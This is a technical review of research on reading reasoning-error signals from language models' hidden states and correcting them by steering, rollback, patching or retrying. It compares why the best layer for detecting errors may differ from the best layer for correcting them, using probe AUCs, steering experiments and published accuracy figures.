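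These rates will not stay the same on other problems. On AIME they would give about 12 more correct answers, but the score did not change. A likely reason is that the repair rate falls towards zero on problems the model can't solve. In the data from Subhnil and colleagues, more than half of the wrong traces were capability gaps, where almost no continuation succeeded even from the start. A better alarm or a one-token rollback would not correct many of those.

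### Three estimates of the alarm's recall

The formula is also a check on the published figures, because all 80 fixed problems must have had an alarm. Gupta and Kumar report enough to estimate recall in three ways.

The confusion table for the 200 held-out problems gives a recall of 0.267. At that recall, the method would have flagged about 95 wrong answers on the test set, of which it fixed 80.

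The failure analysis gives a much higher recall. Of 50 problems that both methods got wrong, 22 (44 percent) had an alarm. At that rate, about 121 of the 276 problems that both methods got wrong would have had one. Adding the 80 fixed problems gives 201 of 356, a recall of 0.57. Sampling error on the 50 problems gives a range of about 0.46 to 0.67.

The highest estimate is the recall of 0.80, calculated earlier from the share of problems with a rollback (62 percent) and the accuracy on the other problems (63 percent).

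| Basis of the estimate | Recall | Wrong answers flagged | Repair rate needed for 80 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion table | 0.267 | 95 | 84% |
| Analysis of 50 failures | 0.57 | 201 | 40% |
| Rollback share and accuracy without rollback | 0.80 | 286 | 28% |

The estimates can't all be right. If recall is 0.267, the one-token repair works 84 percent of the time and the alarm is the weak part. If recall is 0.80, the alarm finds most failures, but most repairs fail. The lower repair rates are more plausible, given how small the push is and how the program chooses it.

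### Four ways of using a probe's signal

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tried four ways of using their correctness probe to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, concluded that all four failed, and described the signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

The first method was steering. The probe's weights w define a direction associated with errors. With ŵ as the same direction at length 1, they changed each hidden state during generation to

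h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

With α = 1, this removes the component of h along the error direction. Larger values reverse the component's sign.

They also used the probe to choose the best of several attempts, asked the model to revise its answers, and patched hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. The patching test used only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and included a version that subtracted the error direction. The table shows accuracy in percent, and arrows show the change from baseline for each test.

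| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, best strength | 53 → 56 | 60 → 64 |
| Steering, α = 8 | 53 → 47 | 60 → 64 |
| Probe chooses from 12 attempts (baseline: random choice) | 56 → 62 | 72 → 70 |
| Majority vote over 12 attempts (baseline: random choice) | 56 → 75 | 72 → 75 |
| Revise every answer | 60 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| Revise only the wrong answers | 60 → 61 | 70 → 71 |
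| Patch in states from a correct trace | 65 → 35 | 33 → 33 |
| Blend the two sets of states equally | 65 → 0 | 33 → 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65 → 65 | 33 → 47 |

The steering gains are small enough to be noise. If the test used 200 problems, as the probe's evaluation did, and steering changed the outcome on 15 percent of them, the standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points. The gains may also be small because the steering direction was poorly chosen. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a linear classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise, so the weights don't necessarily point from wrong states towards right ones. For this reason, they built their own directions from averages.

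A better probe could not have made revision work. Revising only the wrong answers, which is what a perfect alarm would allow, raised accuracy by one point. The 3B model got 40 percent of its answers wrong, so revision fixed only 2.5 percent of them (0.01/0.40). Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, which implies a loss of about 4 points from correct answers that became wrong. Fresh attempts had far more potential. With 12 attempts per problem, at least one was right for 88 percent of the problems with the 3B model and 91 percent with the 7B model.

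The probe couldn't find those correct attempts, which is a failure of detection. Choosing an attempt changes nothing inside the model, so it only needs a signal that ranks attempts at the same problem. Earlier results suggested that these probes rank such attempts poorly, because much of their accuracy comes from recognising hard questions.

The patching result is the main evidence that the signal is not causal, but it is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Yuan and colleagues report that patching makes the output incoherent, and accuracy fell to zero when they blended the two sets of hidden states equally in the 3B model. But a hidden state also encodes the wording and position of its token, so a state from another text may disrupt the model whether or not correctness has a causal direction. Full replacement did less damage than the equal blend, which suggests that blending itself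 caused some of the damage.

Subtracting the error direction avoids much of this disruption, and with it the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33 to 47 percent. The 7B patching results are all consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so the improvement is probably from 5 correct answers to 7. A difference of two problems is too small to show whether the method works. Subtraction made no difference for the 3B model, whose results are consistent with a sample of 23 problems.

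### A more thorough search in a very small model

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely for a direction that would improve reasoning. To keep the computation manageable, they trained a model with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown numbers game in which the model writes out its search.

Each problem gives six numbers and a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. Other moves can make the target unreachable, and the model then has to write a command that restores an earlier state. A program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, which gives exact labels without repeated continuations. The trained model solved 71 percent of its test problems.

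Early in the trace, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. By the end, their AUC was about 0.94, but prediction is easier at that point because the trace often shows whether the search has reached the target.

Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors in three ways: from the weights of a probe, from the difference between average states in correct and incorrect traces, and by optimising a vector to make a correct final answer more likely. They chose the steering settings on validation problems and compared results with and without steering on 256 test problems.

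| Steering vector (attention heads) | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

The first two rows are the best results in these tests. Reversing the vector's direction did not help consistently, and more frequent steering usually broke more answers. Five fixes and three breaks give a net gain of 0.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of about −1.4 to +2.9. This rules out a gain as large as LPSR's in this setting, but not a gain of one or two points.

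The optimised vector rules out one explanation for steering failures, that a probe finds the wrong direction. However, the optimisation adjusted the vector to favour a correct final expression after traces the model had already written. When the search in a trace has gone wrong, the vector has to supply an answer that the trace doesn't contain. The optimisation may never have trained it to improve the search. A four-layer model trained on one game may also represent errors differently from a large language model.

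### When an internal signal does help

Some interventions based on internal signals do change the outcome. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), an earlier paper by Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it answered GSM8K problems without reasoning. For 99.5 percent of problems, at least one state led to the right answer, including many problems where the written reasoning had reached a wrong answer. Some of these successes may be luck, since there were so many positions and layers to try, and identifying a state that works requires already knowing the right answer. States that worked were much more common in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning.

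Liang and colleagues had a more practical success when they used their curvature measure to decide when an agent should think. They tested Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on the airline and shop tasks in the τ-Bench benchmark. Both models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. The program switched this mode on for the next action when the curvature of the path through the last three turns fell below a threshold.

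Average task success rose from 24.1 percent without thinking to 39.6 percent, and average token use fell by 11.2 percent because fewer conversations ran long. But the policy also used thinking in the first two turns of every conversation, before the program could compute any curvature. The averages below, taken over both models and both kinds of task, show how much this contributed.

| When the model thinks | Task success |
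|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Every turn | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then on a curvature alarm | 39.4% |

Thinking on the first two turns accounts for about 11 of the 15 points, and the alarm adds 4.5. (The published 39.6 percent uses the better of two geometric measures in each setting.) Even the 4.5 points may be too high, because Liang and colleagues used a different curvature threshold in three of the four settings and compared several thresholds on at least one of them. Switching on thinking equally often but at random turns would show how much the timing matters. In one setting, a trigger based on the agent's predicted next action reached 39.3 percent, close to the 39.7 percent for curvature, but the best action to use differed between the airline and the shop.

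The alarm only determines when the model reasons further, and any correction comes from that extra reasoning, so this intervention does not depend on a causal direction.

An informal experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found evidence of a causal direction. A researcher cut traces of MATH problems about halfway through and changed the last number in each to create a mistake. In about 21,000 of 49,000 pairs, the change clearly raised the model's scores for words such as "Wait" and "But", which often begin a self-correction. The researcher averaged the difference between the altered and unaltered traces in the residual stream at layer 20 to get the direction.

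Forcing a high value along this direction made the model correct itself when there was no mistake, and forcing a low value made it ignore real mistakes. The direction therefore helps determine whether the model reacts to an error, as well as signaling one. The effect also appeared outside mathematics. The signal rose immediately at the altered number, but it was sometimes strong at a natural mistake that the model never corrected.

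The experiment did not measure whether more answers became correct. It also kept only the pairs in which the model reacted strongly, which favours a direction linked to starting a correction. Still, it suggests why some kinds of steering may work better than others. The same push towards checking can be useful after a wrong sign, product or fact, but each error needs a different correction. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which steering how much a model reflects or switches approach improved accuracy indirectly. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also cites work in which steering a few features linked to reasoning raised accuracy without a written chain of thought.

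### Stopping, retrying and choosing

An alarm can be useful even if nobody knows how to steer the model. One option is to stop generating, as Zhang and colleagues did with little loss of accuracy. The evidence is weaker for very long reasoning, because they capped traces at 10,000 tokens and excluded unfinished ones from parts of their analysis. When Nwadike and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7 percent of traces exceeded 10,000 tokens.

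Retrying is also simpler than steering and may work nearly as well. Islah and colleagues compared the two on problems that models had failed, using token probabilities instead of hidden states to find where a trace might have gone wrong. They steered by mixing the model's token scores with those of the same model before its reasoning training. Retrying solved 860 of the problems, and steering at a random position solved 879. Steering at the detected position did about as well as steering at a random one, so the location of the alarm added little in their tests.

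A new attempt helps only if the alarm can tell good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and each alarm triggers one fresh attempt that replaces the old one. A wrong attempt becomes right with probability p, and a correct one becomes wrong with probability 1 − p. Putting these into the gain formula gives

(1 − p) · r · p − p · q · (1 − p) = p(1 − p)(r − q)

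where r and q are the recall and false-positive rate among attempts at that problem. An alarm that only recognises hard questions flags right and wrong attempts at the same question equally often. Then r equals q, and retrying gains nothing, however high the alarm's AUC across different questions. Choosing among several answers has the same requirement as retrying.

Making one fresh attempt when a perfect alarm fires raises accuracy by at most 25 percentage points, and the gain is that large only on a problem the model solves half the time. If the rates of 26.7 and 22 percent in Gupta and Kumar's confusion table also held among attempts at such a problem, the gain would be 1.2 points.

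## Why might the best layer for detecting errors be a poor layer for correcting them?

Gupta and Kumar's detection score had its highest AUC at layer 14, but correction at that layer barely helped. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 28.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems with no intervention, 29.2 percent with detection and correction both at layer 14, and 44.0 percent with both at layer 16. Gupta and Kumar call this a "detection–correction dissociation" and advise choosing the monitoring layer by how well corrections work there, not by its AUC.

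At layer 14 the method solved only two more problems than ordinary generation. Either the repair rarely changed an answer, or it made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The gap between the two layers is 74 problems, nearly five standard errors even if we treat the two runs as separate samples, so chance can't explain it.

The evidence that layer 14 detects errors better is much weaker. Noise could account for much of the gap between the AUCs of 0.718 at layer 14 and 0.652 at layer 16, and neither AUC measures the performance of the alarm that triggers the repair. The alarm had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.26 at layer 14, and 0.78 and 0.27 at layer 16. If 150 of the 200 traces were wrong, it would have flagged about 39 wrong and 12 correct traces at layer 14, and 40 and 11 at layer 16. Layer 14 therefore gave no better alarm, and these figures don't explain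 why the two layers led to such different results.

### Were the vectors made for layer 16?

Gupta and Kumar suggest that layer 14 has a stronger error signal but too little context for the steering vectors, "which were calibrated at layer 16", to work. They report no measurement of that context. If they used the layer-16 vectors at layer 14, they compared matched vectors with mismatched ones, and the result may be due to the mismatch rather than to layer 14 itself. However, they describe building the vectors at whichever layer the program monitors. Their search over five layers doesn't settle the matter, because they don't state whether they rebuilt the vectors for each one.

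Mismatched vectors may not explain the whole collapse either. Suppose the program adds αδ to the hidden state h after layer 14, and let F(h) be everything that layers 15 and 16 then add. The state after layer 16 changes by

αδ + F(h + αδ) − F(h)

If the small added vector barely changes F, it reaches layer 16 almost intact, much as if the program had added it there. The gain would vanish only if layers 15 and 16 cancelled most of the vector or turned it into something useless.

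The two runs may have differed in other ways. The layer-14 alarm may fire at different tokens, and the program picks its vector by comparing the stored vectors with the layer-14 state. The thresholds and the strength of the push may suit layer 16 better. Different token limits may also have inflated the gain at layer 16. A few more runs on the same 500 problems would separate these explanations.

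| Alarm | Repair | Vectors built at | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | Layer 16 | Layer 16 | 44.0% |
| Layer 14 | Layer 14 | Layer 16, apparently | 29.2% |
| Layer 14 | Layer 14 | Layer 14 | not reported |
| Layer 14 | Layer 16 | Layer 16 | not reported |
| Layer 16 | Layer 14 | Layer 14 | not reported |

If rebuilding the vectors at layer 14 raised accuracy to about 44 percent, the mismatch would be the cause. If that failed but a layer-14 alarm followed by a layer-16 repair succeeded, the cause would be that corrections work better at layer 16. If both failed, the layer-14 alarm would probably be going off at the wrong tokens. Repairing at layer 14 after a layer-16 alarm would be a further check, because it keeps the alarm that worked and changes only the repair layer.

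Rebuilding the vectors takes more than reading the old traces at another layer, because the first phase shift at layer 14 may come at a different token. Each run should use the same token limit, have its thresholds tuned for its own layers, and include a version with random vectors of the same length. Detecting at layer 14 and repairing at layer 16 would make the rollback unnecessary, because the program has the layer-14 state before it computes layer 16 and could add the vector in the same pass.

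### Reading and steering emotions

A study of emotion, rather than reasoning, provides stronger evidence that the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied five emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained linear probes to recognise the emotion in an input. To steer a model towards joy, for example, they subtracted the average hidden state for neutral inputs from the average for joyful ones, removed the two main directions of variation in the data, and added the result during generation. They rebuilt the vector at every layer and scaled it to 12 percent of the hidden state's length, so mismatched vectors can't explain their results. A separate classifier measured how much the emotion increased in the generated text.

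| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

They count layers from 0, as Gupta and Kumar do, so layer 27 is the last in the Qwen model. Adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the probability of joy by 0.021, and adding a random vector of the same length raised it by 0.019. The joy vector therefore had no specific effect at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

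Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold advantage for the better layers, but they compared steering at four layers at once with steering at layer 27 alone. When each layer was steered alone, layer 18 raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times as much as layer 27. Even this ratio is unreliable, because layer 27's effect is close to zero and the confidence intervals of both effects include zero. A larger sweep of all 28 layers gives better evidence. The effect was near zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27, and the best layer was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

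The separation between reading and steering is also less sharp than the table suggests. In the Qwen model, the probe had already reached 95 percent of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. Probe accuracy and steering effect were moderately correlated across layers, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count the two as separate if the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion, and a small amount of noise can move the peak of a nearly flat curve by several layers. The result for MiniCPM is the least certain, since adding the joy vector at four of its layers had no detectable effect.

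For reasoning errors, the study shows that a probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether steering will work there, even with vectors made for each layer. It doesn't show that layer 16 should be better than layer 14. Steering worked best before the probe's best layer in the Qwen and Phi models, and after it in MiniCPM. Gupta and Kumar's repair also worked better after the best detection layer. The best steering layers were between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the network. In Llama-3-8B, layer 16 is at 52 percent and layer 14 is just outside this range at 45 percent, but three models are too few to establish the range's limits.

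The task is also easier than correcting mathematics. The researchers know the target in advance, and a push towards joy can help on almost any prompt, whereas each reasoning error needs its own correction.

### Predicting where steering will work

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested steering on prompts with a one-token answer, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Paris is the capital of". Billa used the logit lens to measure how often the right answer was the highest-scoring token at each layer. This share predicted fairly well where steering would work. In the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B, the share was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of question, and steering worked best between layers 22 and 24.

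A trained probe did not help in choosing the layer to steer, because it classified the answers with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including the early layers where steering had no effect. A probe can use any combination of thousands of activation values that separates two sets of examples, while the logit lens uses the weights the model itself uses to score tokens.

Logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the network, so depth alone could produce some of the correlation between them. After Billa controlled for depth, the correlation pooled over the five kinds of question was 0.51. For geography questions, the correlation was no longer statistically significant, and steering at the recommended layer produced almost none of the effect available at the best layer.

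This measure does not explain the difference between layers 14 and 16 either. In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Gupta and Kumar used, the logit lens found none of the answers in the first 70 to 80 percent of the network. Both layers are well before that point, so by this measure, steering should fail at both.

Billa found that steering worked at a middle layer when it targeted refusal, a general behaviour, rather than a specific answer. By analogy, steering a model to check its work might succeed at a middle layer, while steering it to replace a plus sign with a minus might need a later one. Nobody has compared the two on the same reasoning errors.

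Raising the next-token probability of a chosen answer also differs from correcting a mistake. When Gemma answered a prompt wrongly, the right answer was the logit lens's top prediction at the measured layer in at most 17 percent of cases, so a correction would usually have to supply the right answer.

### Do later layers use what the probe reads?

Errors may be easy to detect at a layer but hard to correct there because later layers don't use the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. Suppose the state has two entries, (1, 1) when the reasoning is right and (−1, −1) when it is wrong, and later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first entry will be perfectly accurate, but changing that entry will not affect the output. Billa's results for early layers fit this account, as do Yuan and colleagues' failed attempts to steer with a correctness probe.

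Mehrafarin and Konstas tested causal use on reasoning tasks most directly. In the patching experiments described earlier, they labelled each copied hidden state by whether it led to the right answer, then trained linear probes to predict these labels for new questions. The average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. Probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position scored only about 0.55 and 0.53, so position in the reasoning explained little of the original probes' performance.

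To test whether the model uses the difference between the two kinds of state, they turned the answer-only run's hidden state towards either the average of the states that had worked or the average of those that had failed. With Llama, the first change raised accuracy from 46 to 80 percent, and the second lowered it from 46 to 9 percent. The two averages for a question came from the same chain of thought at the same layer and were only about 27 degrees apart, so later layers clearly responded to the difference.

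This is strong evidence that the hidden states contain information the model can use, but it doesn't show that the model uses an error signal. The researchers labeled each state by trying it and checking its effect, so the states that worked had already proved useful. A correctness probe instead learns from whether the original answer was right. A state can clearly indicate that the answer is wrong without containing anything that would lead to the right one.

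Random disturbance also accounts for some successful patches. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 percent of the patches still gave the right answer.

The 25-task study also shows that corrections can work better in some layers than in others, even when probes read those layers equally well. The table compares the probes' performance with the accuracy after the researchers turned the state towards the average state from successful attempts, which they computed separately for each layer.

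| Model | Layer | Probe AUC | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 0.819 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 0.836 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 0.838 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 0.795 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 0.796 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 0.794 | 85% |

In Qwen, the probe was equally accurate at all three layers, but the model's accuracy after the change ranged from 76 to 85 percent depending on the layer. So layers that were equally useful for detecting errors were not equally useful for correcting them, on tasks that included arithmetic and logic. This difference is much smaller than the one between layers 14 and 16, and changing even the worst of the three layers raised accuracy by 24 points. The study covered only late layers.

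The earlier patching experiments on GSM8K tested layers throughout Llama-3.1-8B. Patching worked best at layer 17, counting from 1, which is layer 16 in Gupta and Kumar's numbering. About 33 percent of patches worked there, only slightly above the 31 percent average for the middle layers. If Gupta and Kumar's repair method behaves similarly, moving it by two layers should make little difference once the vectors fit the new layer. The comparison is indirect, because patching replaces an entire state at the start of an answer, while their method adds a small vector in the middle of one.

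### The direction that detects and the direction that repairs

Even when the model uses the information, pushing along a probe's weights may change the wrong thing. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is s + n, where s is 1 for right reasoning and −1 for wrong reasoning, and n is unrelated noise. The second entry contains only n/5. The best linear probe has weights (1, −5), because

(s + n) − 5(n/5) = s

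The noise cancels, so the probe recovers s exactly. But the average states for right and wrong reasoning differ only in the first entry, so the direction from wrong to right is (1, 0). Its cosine with the probe's weights is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Steering along the weights would mostly change the second entry, which contains no information about the error.

Real probes show the same pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the difference between the model's average state when it succeeded and its average state when it failed. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. Training on different questions also changed the weights more than it changed the averages. These results are a good reason not to judge whether steering can work from tests that push only along a probe's weights.

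Using averages doesn't solve the whole problem, because the directions that worked in the patching study were specific to each question.

Gupta and Kumar's detector, which has no weights, flags a large angle between neighbouring states, but that angle does not show which correction the solution needs. They reviewed 50 problems that the method failed to solve and attributed 15 of the failures to a vector that did not redirect the solution enough. In 7 others, the repair fixed one error but the detector missed a later one. A higher AUC at layer 14 would not help with the 15 failures where the detector had already caught the error.

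### Too few layers left, or layers that undo the push

Steering near the end of the network leaves few layers to turn the change into a different answer. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the word for an emotion entered the Qwen model's 50 highest-scoring tokens. The median was layer 23, a few layers after the best layer for steering. They suggest that steering works best after the model has formed a stable representation of the emotion but before it has selected a word.

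They turn this into a formula in which the effect at layer L is proportional to

max(0, a(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here a(L) is the probe's accuracy, L_max is the last layer, and θ and τ are constants fitted separately for each model. The formula gives the right steering layer for Qwen and misses by one layer for Phi-4. For MiniCPM, it predicts layer 10, but the best layer was 19. A formula with two adjustable constants can easily match the position of one peak, so the results for Qwen and Phi-4 only weakly support it.

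A lack of remaining layers can't explain why layer 14 did worse than layer 16 in Llama. Layer 14 has 17 layers after it, two more than layer 16, so it should have done slightly better if that were the reason. Billa's results also show that steering a single token can work very late in a network.

More layers after a push also mean more chances to cancel it. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to rate the emotions in a story after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its hidden states. When they pushed a state along a probe's weights at a single layer, probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon faded and the ratings stayed the same. Pushing at every layer from 7 to 14 made the effect last to the output.

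Bigelow and colleagues describe this as later layers correcting the intervention. But later layers don't cancel every change, since a vector built from the difference between two averages did change the ratings when applied at a single layer. The probe's weights may have been a poor direction for steering, which would make this another case where the detecting and repairing directions differ. The later probes also measure only what lies along their own directions, so the change could remain in the residual stream without affecting their readings.

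Gupta and Kumar could check for cancellation by running the model with and without the push at one flagged token and subtracting the two hidden states at each later layer. Cancellation would be a good explanation if the difference shrank at layers 15 and 16 after a push at layer 14, but persisted through the following layers after a push at layer 16. If it persisted in both cases, the cause would have to be something else, such as the choice of tokens.

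Intervening more often is risky. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied their full rotation at every generated token instead of once before the answer, accuracy fell to 6 percent in both models.

### Late alarms and problems out of reach

A correction may also fail because the alarm comes too late. On average, Gupta and Kumar's alarms at layer 16 came earlier in a solution than the median unrecoverable step in Subhnil and colleagues' data, but the two studies used different models and problems. Longer rollbacks lowered accuracy. This doesn't suggest that the alarms were slightly late, but the mistake could still have occurred several sentences earlier.

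Late alarms would explain the difference between the two layers only if the layer-14 alarm fired later than the layer-16 alarm, or at less useful tokens. The kind of token may matter more than the layer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patches from verbs in Llama's reasoning gave the right answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for arithmetic operators and 13 percent for the numbers they act on. The range across layers was narrower, from 18 to 33 percent. If the layer-14 alarm tended to fire at different kinds of token, corrections at layer 14 could succeed less often even if both layers were equally suitable for correction. Comparing the tokens flagged at each layer on the same solutions would test this.

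Patches taken from early in the reasoning also worked more often, with a success rate of 34 percent for the first quarter and 22 percent for the last. However, all of these patches went into a run that had not yet produced any text, so the result does not measure how well a late correction works in a solution that already contains a mistake.

Some problems are beyond the model, and no choice of layer will help with them. Gupta and Kumar's method gained nothing on the AIME set, but it did help with some hard problems, raising accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 from 10.4 to 24.6 percent. The patching studies found right answers to even more questions. For Llama, 96 percent of the questions in the 25-task study had at least one hidden state that led to the right answer. But the researchers tried an average of 185 states per question, and many questions had only a few possible answers,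 so some of these successes were probably luck.

Unsolvable problems limit what any repair can achieve, but they can't explain why the best layer for detecting errors is a poor one for correcting them, because both runs used the same 500 problems. At layer 16, the method could solve at least 74 of the problems it failed to solve at layer 14.
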